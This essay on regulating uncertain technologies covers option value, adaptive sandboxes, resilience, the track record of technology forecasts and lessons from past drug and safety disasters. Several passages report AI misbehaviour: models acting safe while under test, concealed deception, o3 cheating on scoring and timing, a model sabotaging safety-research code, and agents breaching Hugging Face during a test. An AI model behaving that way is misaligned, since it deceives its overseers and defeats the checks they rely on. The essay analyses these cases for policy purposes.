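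How long the technology would be in use also matters. If it would be in use for ten periods instead of two, deploying it irreversibly is worth 20, while waiting one period to learn the truth is worth 72. Waiting seven periods would still be better than deploying immediately, but waiting eight would not. If the technology is reversible, waiting one period still loses only 2.

Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. They may learn from research, simulation or experience in another country, but a government that bans a technology and funds no research is in the situation described in the third row of the table. Delay itself can also do irreversible harm. If the technology is a cure, some patients will die before the second period. The calculation should include these deaths, which would lower the value of waiting.

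Option value applies to rules too, because a permanent ban may destroy the skills and companies that people would need if they changed their minds, while a temporary limit keeps choices open. The case for early action is therefore much stronger when governments can lift the precaution later.

### What a trial can miss

The figure of 7.6 assumes that a small trial always reveals the harm. Suppose instead that it reveals the harm of a harmful technology with probability *q*, and that people expand the technology whenever they see nothing wrong. The value of an irreversible trial is then

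2.2 + 5.4*q*.

If the trial catches half of the harmful cases, it is worth 4.9. Immediate full deployment is worth 4, so the trial is better only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of revealing the harm. A trial that cannot reveal the harm is worth 2.2, and it may also mislead people. An official who takes its lack of observed harm as proof of safety will expect 10 from the second period, when the correct expectation is still 2.

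Some harms appear only at full scale. If one bank uses a program to decide when to sell shares, its sales may hardly affect the market, but if every bank uses the same program, they may all sell at once and cause a crash. Other harms, such as a cancer that develops over twenty years, take longer to appear than the trial lasts. An AI system might also behave well in a trial because it can detect that people are testing it, or because it doesn't yet have the abilities that would make it dangerous.

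A trial is evidence of safety only if there is reason to expect that the harm would show up in it. For common side effects in drug trials, that reason is fairly good, because a drug acts on each patient separately and doctors can compare patients with a control group. But a trial with 500 people may provide almost no evidence about a technology whose danger comes from interactions among millions of users.

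### A limit that rises with the evidence

The two-period example leaves out the fact that the people who deploy a technology usually know more about it than its regulators do, and usually want to go further. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model this situation mathematically in *Robust Technology Regulation*.

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful to society, and its effect grows with its development or deployment. A firm chooses how far to develop or deploy it, and can't go back. The firm is more willing than the regulator to take risks, perhaps because it keeps most of the profit and bears only part of the damage, or because it is racing its competitors. Both learn as the technology advances, but the firm knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more. The regulator can impose taxes, subsidies or limits, and can change them as she learns.

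The regulator doesn't know what else the firm may learn or exactly how bold it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome, which they find is an adaptive sandbox. The firm can expand up to a limit without paying extra tax, but it is not allowed to go further. The regulator raises the limit when her own evidence becomes more reassuring and lowers it when the evidence gets worse. She sets it at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information.

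The proof has two cases. If the firm stops before the limit, the regulator would also stop if she had the firm's information, because the firm knows at least as much as she does and is more willing to take risks. If the firm continues to the limit, the result is the one she would have chosen anyway. So the sandbox never leaves her worse off, on average, than controlling the technology directly. No rule can guarantee her more, because the firm might know nothing that she doesn't.

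The hard limit protects against a pattern that Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and a harmful one has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster at each stage of its expansion. After five stages without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to about 13%. This lower estimate is reasonable, because the absence of disasters is some evidence of safety.

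Now suppose the next stage would bring a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 90 if it is harmful, of which the firm would bear 30. Judging by that stage alone, the firm would benefit from continuing if the chance of harm is below 25%, but society would benefit only if it is below 10%. At 13%, the firm has good reason to be more confident than it was, but it still shouldn't go ahead. The chance of harm would fall below 10% only after eight quiet stages, and the firm would have to go through stages that are too risky for society to reach that point.

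In the worst case that Koh and Sanguanmoo identify, bad news comes at just the rate that keeps the firm willing to continue. A beneficial technology then always reaches its maximum, and a harmful one advances as far as possible before anyone discovers the harm. They conclude that a little learning can be worse than none. They think this pattern is likely when harms are rare and extreme, as with pandemics from laboratory research, financial crises or AI catastrophes.

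A tax can fail badly here, because a tax right for today's beliefs becomes too weak as the firm grows more confident. In one of the paper's examples, the regulator has a risk aversion of 2 on a standard scale, and the tax rises in proportion to the level of the technology. If the firm's risk aversion is 1.6, the regulator's worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 as the technology's maximum size grows, but if it is 1.4, her losses grow without limit. Subsidies inside a sandbox also cause trouble, because a firm paid to continue will give less weight to bad news.

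The result depends on strong assumptions. The regulator must be able to observe how far the technology has gone and enforce the limit, which is difficult if developers can move abroad or work in secret. She also has to be more cautious than the firm, and a government that wants to win an arms race may not be. Even without a hard limit, losses are not always unlimited. If the regulator knows how bold the firm is, as in the tax example, they are unlimited only when the firm is sufficiently bolder than she is. If she doesn't know, the proof requires the possible damage to grow much faster than the possible benefit. The guarantee is also designed for someone who cares about the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that focusing on the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but they think it suits risky technologies.

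Their result gives the form of the rule but not the level of the limit. To set that level, the regulator needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful, and nobody has a reliable one for AI. A pessimist and an optimist could both accept the theorem, yet the pessimist could set the limit near zero and the optimist could set it far above anything that exists.

The model also works only if the regulator can learn independently. The regulator can do this in a drug trial because the company tests the drug on a growing number of people by methods that others can check. Koh and Sanguanmoo think AI is harder to learn about and, citing Casper and colleagues, suggest that regulators may have to pay for evidence. Without such evidence, the regulator would never move the limit, and the adaptive sandbox would become an ordinary cap.

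### Resilience and preparation

Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they prefer to build society's resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model has no information about whether a marketer or a thief will send the persuasive email it writes, so restrictions on the model would either block honest uses or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. For the same reason, they favor screening orders for dangerous biological materials whether or not the buyer used AI.

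They oppose policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as requiring a licence to build models. The knowledge needed to build them is already widespread, and training costs keep falling. A world that relied on these limits would also be unprepared if someone stole or leaked a model. When many products depend on the same model, one flaw can affect all of them.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a sequel published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, accepts that precaution is sometimes justified but says that it needs stronger reasons than other policies. It estimates that restricting access to the best models gains a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind. It also admits that governments have invested too little in resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to provide money. When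 the internet made new attacks possible, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites before defences improved.

That admission weakens their case somewhat. They reject restrictions partly because governments would struggle to enforce them, but resilience also depends on governments doing what they have mostly failed to do. A delay of a few months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that more time could help defenders, and their objection is stronger against a permanent restriction than against a short delay.

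Building resilience is also a way of acting before the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend transparency requirements, incident reports, early warning systems and whistleblower protection, and expect these to help whatever AI turns out to be. Casper and colleagues list many of the same measures. The remaining dispute is mostly about restrictions on building and releasing models. Because a society can't recover from an event that destroys it, this dispute is important for any danger that no filter or screening programme could contain.

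In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later by hiring experts, setting up secure testing and giving agencies flexible legal powers. These preparations take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may be too late. The plan leaves governments free to intervene or do nothing, and gives them good information for making that decision.

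The plan protects people only if the government uses its powers in time. A skilled agency that needs six months to reach a decision can't stop something that happens in a week. Winter and Bullock accept that if severe risks begin to appear, preparation may no longer be enough and stronger rules might be necessary. Their policy therefore still relies on a warning, though one that comes much earlier and is less clear than a disaster.

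### Small probabilities of vast harm

Opponents of early action object that the argument for it can justify almost any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a large enough imagined disaster outweighs every ordinary concern, even if its probability is tiny.

A vast possible loss can also support opposite policies. If halting a technology lowered the chance of one catastrophe by one in a billion but raised the chance of another by two in a billion, the halt would do more harm than good, and nobody can measure differences that small. Winter and Bullock argue similarly against the claim that extinction would be an infinite loss. They say powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so its benefits may be infinite too. They add that if democracies restricted AI, authoritarian states would almost certainly keep developing it.

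Winter and Bullock use a similar argument for their own plan. They would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on preparation. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, they say, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify it a thousand times over. Five per cent is far from tiny, but they don't say how large the benefit would be, and the enormous stakes make that omission easy to miss. The argument is still safer when used to justify preparation than prohibition, because money spent on unneeded inspectors does limited damage.

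Not everyone who favours early action relies on a tiny probability of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is likely if anyone builds superintelligent AI. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Such estimates may be wrong, but people buy fire insurance against smaller chances, so critics have to argue that the estimates are unfounded rather than too small to matter.

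Option value also gives limited weight to irreversible harm. In the two-period example, where the loss is 30 units a period, waiting to learn is better than irreversible deployment only if the chance of harm is above one in seven. If the chance were 1%, the loss would have to exceed 495 units a period to justify waiting. Someone who wants a precaution against an unlikely harm must therefore defend an estimate of the damage as well as point out that it is irreversible.

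### Whether small failures resemble large ones

In 2022, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument. He agreed that developers must succeed on the first occasion when failure would be catastrophic. But he argued that they can learn useful things before then by studying weaker systems, building small models of the expected failures and testing ways of looking inside a system.

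Christiano didn't think this removed the danger. Nothing forces a developer to solve the problems found in small experiments before building a larger system, and people may disagree about which experiments resemble the real danger. He thought these obstacles made the task much harder for institutions than for scientists. If he is right, rules could help by requiring developers to investigate small failures and show that their remedies work before they build larger systems.

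Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about what happens without such rules. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes this too literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner will shut it down. They argue that a system with that fault would never get the chance to do great damage, because organisations give important work only to machines that have done well at less important work.

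This is a good argument about clumsy systems, whose faults show up early, but it is less convincing about a system that behaves well only while it is weak or under observation. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem that developers can work on throughout development, with help from AI that detects deception. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a capable enough system will conceal the fault until it is too late.

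In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, rejects the comparison with ordinary technology for another reason. It predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and it expects the resulting systems to be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer apply. If the group is right, we may learn little about those systems from the failures of today's models. Both this prediction and the opposite one, that later systems will fail in familiar ways, are forecasts about a hypothetical technology.

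People who judge risk only by past damage can be misled, even about a familiar kind of failure. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. The successes made engineers more willing to disregard safety warnings. Casper and colleagues use the case to criticise reliance on past results, but it also supports Christiano, since people could have acted on those warnings.

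Infectious disease is a simpler example. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one case will end after about ten cases. If the average is 1.1, it may spread through a whole population. Someone who only counted the deaths from a hundred small outbreaks of the first disease would be reassured, but someone who measured how fast it spread would see that a slight change could start an epidemic. The small outbreaks would be useful evidence about the large one, as long as people studied why they ended.

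Researchers can look for similar evidence about AI. If a remedy for deception in one generation of models also works in the next, including in situations the developers didn't design as tests, that supports Christiano's view that people can learn in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case if each remedy works only until the models become more capable. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 may count as warnings of this kind, but only if investigators find out why they happened and whether a stronger system would do the same thing for the same reason.

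## How well predictions about technology have held up

Several researchers have checked how many old forecasts about technology came true. The success rates they found range from 14% to 76%. Much of that difference comes from which forecasts they chose and what they counted as a success, so policymakers can learn very little from a single figure.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with scientific backgrounds rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% passed, with an average rating of "Okay" or better.

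The judges gave high marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers, and low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, quote Albright's explanation that the costs of computer and communication technologies were already falling steadily in 1967 while their capabilities rose.

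Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they had a separate list for 25 less likely innovations, on which they would have offered roughly even odds. He infers that they expected at least 90 of the main 100 to come true. He also warns that we can't tell whether 45% is a good score, because nobody asked other well-informed people in 1967 what they expected.

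Older forecasts did about as well. Wise (1976) found in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did at best slightly better than other people, and experts in the relevant field had no advantage.

### How the rule for a hit changes the score

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore passed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026)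 reports that an extension of the study, which checked 1,055 forecasts, again found that short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones and that forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same 30% rule to 16 reports from 1964 to 2000 that looked at least ten years ahead. The reports covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, used a much more generous rule to score 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020. The forecasts came from five publications of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. They counted a forecast as entirely correct if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, a commercial product or a system in trial use,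 and they gave partial credit to forecasts that were partly right.

| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, all for 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better from eight judges | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 34% at ten years; 33% at 11–20; 36% beyond 20 |
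| Kott and Perconti | 81, nearly all for 2020 | System available anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a guided mortar round for 2020, and an army had one by 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but it would fail under the 30% rule, which would require the round to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. The more generous rule makes sense for a research manager who wants to know which projects may eventually work, but a legislator deciding when a law should take effect needs the stricter 30% rule.

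The 30% rule also gives distant forecasts more room for error, because the allowance grows with the forecast period. The window is six years for a ten-year forecast and eighteen for a thirty-year one. This may partly explain why Mullins found no decline in accuracy with distance. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a steep decline, so the choice of documents probably mattered too.

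Mullins found that forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert opinion 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. The trend forecasts came mainly from three reports, with success rates of 68% for NASA's, 43% for a United Nations report on cities and 20% for one by the UN's food agency. With so few reports, the gap between methods may reflect differences in authors or subjects.

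Albright's judges rated every forecast on the list, including many that were ambiguous. Kott and Perconti, like Mullins, left out forecasts too vague to check. The people who wrote the more precise forecasts may also have thought more carefully than average. Mullins could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. Even some of those were puzzling, such as the 1964 report's prediction that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

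Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction. Their list also includes one forecast that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one, so one of the two was almost certain to be right and the other wrong. They published their assessment in 2018, two years before the forecasts' 2020 deadline. They still recommended such forecasts to NATO's research managers in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

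They admit that they did not count the technologies nobody predicted, which is a more serious gap. Someone who names ten inventions and sees eight of them appear scores 80%, even if the most important invention was not on the list. A government that used the list to decide what to regulate would have been unprepared for that invention.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that it is difficult to learn much from this kind of record. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether a 50% success rate reflects overconfidence or appropriate uncertainty. They usually had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. The studies also seldom compare their forecasts with a simple alternative. In one that Kott and Perconti describe, a 1981 panel predicted whether each of 18 developments in mental health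 care would happen within 30 years, and was right about 13 of them (72%), but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

Forecasters have done too well, especially on computing, for the future of technology to be called unknowable. But under most of these rules they have been wrong about half the time or more, even on subjects they chose themselves.

### Forecasts of artificial intelligence

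*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be wrong. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date that near makes the work seem important, but the forecaster may have retired before it arrives. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

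Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. This became their best-known result, but it was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, some people, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

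Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Selection may explain the difference, since people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* mentions this bias but still describes AI predictions as "potentially fairly informative".

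The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a better test, because its participants stated probabilities and answered the same questions. In 2025 the institute checked the questions whose deadlines had passed. On four measures of AI progress, the trained forecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to the results that occurred, and the AI experts about 25%. One question was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The trained forecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

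The same participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies, including cheap hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they did not consistently underestimate what engineers could do. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the results can't show whether the experts' 3% or the forecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth.

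The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI soon takes over most AI research. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which it later revised to "more like 75%". At 65%, something that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three. That is a fairly small error for such a dramatic forecast, although the group was grading its own predictions and the boldest ones could not yet be checked.

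People who follow AI closely still disagree about what comes next. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published new estimates from its expert panel. Assuming that human-level AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median trained forecaster in 2047. To count as human-level, an AI has to outperform a professional in the top tenth of their field in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. This is a reason to take earlier dates seriously, but a system can do well on a benchmark long before it can do the job the benchmark imitates.

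### Predicting what a technology will do to people

Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. His results also varied by subject. According to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, 78% of 18 forecasts about new materials were right, but only 18% of 22 forecasts about housing. Housing may be harder to predict because a new kind of house has to suit buyers, lenders and building inspectors, while a new material mostly just has to work.

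Kott and Perconti deliberately did not assess whether armies had adopted a technology, because adoption depends on wars and budgets as well as engineering. Their 76% score covers whether a machine would exist and roughly what form it would take, so it is not evidence that anyone foresaw how the machine would change warfare. Forecasts about sensors, software and communications scored 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. AI belongs in the more predictable group, but only with respect to its capabilities.

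Sometimes a technology works but people don't want it. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, gave the example of automated grocery and department stores, which Kahn and Wiener had expected. Kay's judgment was perhaps premature, because many people now order their groceries online instead of going to a shop. He was right that feasibility had not been enough, but he underestimated the appeal of the same idea in a different form.

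In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better within five years. Software has since matched or beaten radiologists on some kinds of scan. But radiologists also do other work, hospitals adopted the software slowly, and cheaper scans may increase the number that doctors order. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. A government that had followed Hinton's advice would have created a shortage of radiologists, even though his forecast was partly right.

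Fye and colleagues found that experts are also better at predicting whether something will happen than when. The forecasts they studied gave dates that were too early about as often as too late, so a policymaker can't correct for the error by adding a few years to every date. A rule that depends on a predicted date is therefore unreliable, even when nobody doubts that the technology is coming.

### Five arguments and what became of them

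Counting correct forecasts ignores the reasons people gave for them. The table compares five well-known arguments about technologies that did not yet exist at the time.

| What people claimed | What the claim rested on | What happened | What people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating nanomachines could destroy life on Earth | The example of bacteria and the arithmetic of doubling | Nobody has built such a machine | Possible harm from simple particles in ordinary products |
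| Driverless cars will have to choose whom to kill | A philosophical thought experiment | Cars hit people whom their software had failed to recognise or keep track of | Faulty perception and inattentive human supervisors |
| Neutrons could set off a nuclear chain reaction | Known physics, with one fact missing | Physicists found the missing fact in 1939, and the United States built bombs by 1945 | Which element would work |
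| A quantum computer could break common encryption | A mathematical proof | New encryption standards appeared in 2024, before any machine that could break the old ones | The date, and weaknesses in some of the replacements |
| AI systems will exploit the measures used to reward them | The logic of optimisation and a few small examples | Leading models did so in tests in 2025 and 2026 | That a model might know what its user wanted and cheat anyway |

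The engineer Eric Drexler calculated in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that a machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would have about 68 billion descendants after ten hours. The arithmetic is right, since ten hours allow 36 doublings and 2^36 is about 68.7 billion. Drexler noted that machines in a bottle would soon run out of chemicals. A catastrophe would require machines that could feed on almost anything outdoors, as some bacteria can. Nobody knew how to design such machines, and manufacturers had no obvious reason to want them. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague wrote that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators.

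By 2008, companies were putting ordinary nanoparticles into sunscreens and coatings. That year, researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused damage similar to that from asbestos. A ban on self-replicating machines would not have reduced the risk from these nanotubes.

The debate about driverless cars focused on a version of the trolley problem, in which a car with failed brakes must hit one group of people or another. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million answers to such questions from around the world. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept failing to predict her path. The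 designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The trolley problem assumes that the car has exact information about who is in front of it and what will happen to them, which the Cruise car lacked. The thought experiment may still help people decide how a car should divide small risks between, for example, its passengers and a cyclist. But it drew attention to a choice that cars rarely face and away from whether they could detect what was around them.

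In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and looked for a way to do it. He realised that if an element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would multiply. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, and he spent years on the wrong ones.

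By December 1938 Szilard had more or less given up, and he told the Admiralty that it need not keep the patent. Within weeks he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. Experiments in New York and Paris in early 1939 showed that uranium released extra neutrons. An official judging Szilard by his results at the end of 1938 would have had good reason to ignore him.

Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission. A French team published anyway in April 1939, but from 1940 American and British physicists mostly kept their results to themselves. This took little effort and probably slowed Germany somewhat, but it also alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he noticed that Western journals were no longer printing papers on fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin.

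Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could quickly find the prime factors of very large numbers. Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages depends on this being impractical. The proof showed which systems would fail if someone built such a machine, though not whether anyone would. Engineers could therefore start designing replacements that rely on other mathematical problems.

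The cryptographer Michele Mosca later showed why nobody needs to know the date to decide when to start. Let *x* be the number of years that a piece of information has to stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. There is already a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*,

because spies can copy encrypted files today and read them later. If medical records must stay private for 15 years and a hospital system needs 10 years to change its software, a machine that arrives in 20 years is too early. The hospital should therefore start now unless it is confident that *z* is more than 25.

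The American standards agency NIST asked for new encryption methods that could resist quantum computers in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Under a 2025 EU roadmap, member states should begin switching to such methods by the end of 2026 and finish for critical infrastructure by the end of 2030. Estimates of how soon a quantum computer could break current encryption have been unstable. In 2019 researchers thought that breaking a common type of key would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer; a 2025 estimate was under one million. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that can do this. The early start gave researchers time to find flaws in the candidate replacements. In 2022 two mathematicians broke one of them in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

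The warning about AI systems began with the observation that a system that maximises a score will find ways to raise it that its designers didn't intend. In the early 1980s one rule in a program called Eurisko gained credit by adding its own name to the discoveries of other rules. A 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, one of the case studies in Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, discussed machines that counterfeit their own signals of success. Omohundro expected advanced systems to guard against this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, was less optimistic and gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so closes its eyes.

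In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one task, instead of making a program run faster, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned that, and tampered with the timing. When METR asked the model afterwards whether this was what the user had wanted, it answered no all ten times. Many early warnings were about machines that misunderstand their instructions, but this model evidently had enough information to describe its instructions correctly.

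That November, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The general warning was correct, but it did not include predictions of how often such cheating would happen or how serious it would be. The later claim that such cheating will lead to a loss of human control is still a forecast.

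### What the better arguments had in common

Shor, Szilard and the researchers who worried about reward measures could all explain how their predictions would come true. Shor had a proof, and Szilard's explanation had one gap that an experiment could fill. Drexler's replicators needed a series of inventions that nobody had made, each of them doubtful, so it was very unlikely that all of them would succeed. The trolley problem began with a car already facing the choice, with no account of how it got there.

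The better arguments also described a specific failure. Engineers who were warned that quantum computers would break a particular method of encryption knew what to replace, whereas a general warning about privacy would have given them nothing to act on. Similarly, anyone who has read about the robot that closes its eyes can check whether an AI system has access to its own scoring program. Specific claims are also easier to refute. In 1942 some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Because the proposed mechanism was clear, their colleagues could calculate how much energy the burning air would lose, and they concluded before the first test in 1945 that the fire could not sustain itself.

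In the better cases, people could do something useful early without spending much. Physicists could delay a publication, and cryptographers could hold a competition. In 2024 the White House estimated that changing the encryption of federal systems would cost about $7 billion by 2035, but the early work cost far less and would have been worth having even if quantum computers had arrived much later than expected. Shor's proof gave little support to a ban on quantum research in 1994.

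These features suggest which warnings deserve attention first, but five cases chosen by hand, with the outcomes already known, can't show how well the features predict success. People remember Szilard because he was right. Dozens of forgotten inventors may have described an equally clear mechanism that lacked one fact nobody ever found, and for five years Szilard's idea looked like one of these. The verdict on the nanomachines is also provisional, since nobody has built one as of 2026 but that may change.

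A proper test would start with all the warnings published in a past year, such as 1990. One group of researchers would record the features of each argument without knowing what happened, and another would check the outcomes. The test would also have to include technologies that caused harm nobody had warned about. Until someone does this, a policymaker can reasonably look more closely at warnings that describe a clear mechanism and a specific failure, and then consider the consequences of being wrong.

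## What earlier technologies show about learning from failure

The history of older technologies gives some evidence on whether failures appear in time for people to repair the damage and whether institutions then change their rules.

| Case | Time until someone saw the harm | Deaths or losses | Rule that followed | Did it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, a medicine (US, 1937) | Five weeks from first sale | More than 100 deaths | Evidence of safety before sale (1938) | Not on this scale in the US; the same solvent has killed hundreds elsewhere |
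| Thalidomide, a sedative (1957–61) | Four years from first sale | About 10,000 children harmed worldwide | Evidence of effectiveness and reports of side effects (US, 1962) | Some cases in Brazil, where doctors use the drug against leprosy |
| TWA Flight 514 (US, 1974) | At once | 92 deaths | Confidential reports of near misses (1975–76) | Similar crashes continued but became much rarer |
| Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant (US, 1979) | Hours | No known deaths; about $1 billion to clean up | Better training, instruments and emergency plans | No core has melted in a US power plant since |
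| Asbestos | About 20 years from the start of large-scale mining | 250,000–400,000 deaths projected in the EU over 35 years | Dust rules in Britain (1931), bans much later | The harm never stopped |
| Tobacco | Decades | Millions of deaths | A warning on American packets (1966) | The harm continues |
| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | 11 years from the theory (1974) to the ozone hole (1985) | Additional skin cancers, number uncertain | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Illegal production in the 2010s, which scientists detected |

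These cases are famous mostly because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often people learn from failure. They are more useful for working out what helped or hindered that learning.

### Two drug disasters

The Massengill company in Tennessee made its elixir by dissolving sulfanilamide, a drug against infections, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. It checked the mixture's flavour but not its safety, because no law required safety tests. After doctors in Tulsa reported deaths, federal inspectors tracked down almost all the unused medicine. They could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

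A bill to reform drug law had been before Congress since 1933, and the deaths led Congress to pass a version of it in June 1938. From then on, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, though it could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within 60 days.

That law helped protect Americans from thalidomide, which went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and was taken by many women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, was still asking the American distributor for better safety data in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe deformities in babies. About 20,000 Americans had received it in so-called trials, but officials identified only 17 affected births in the United States.

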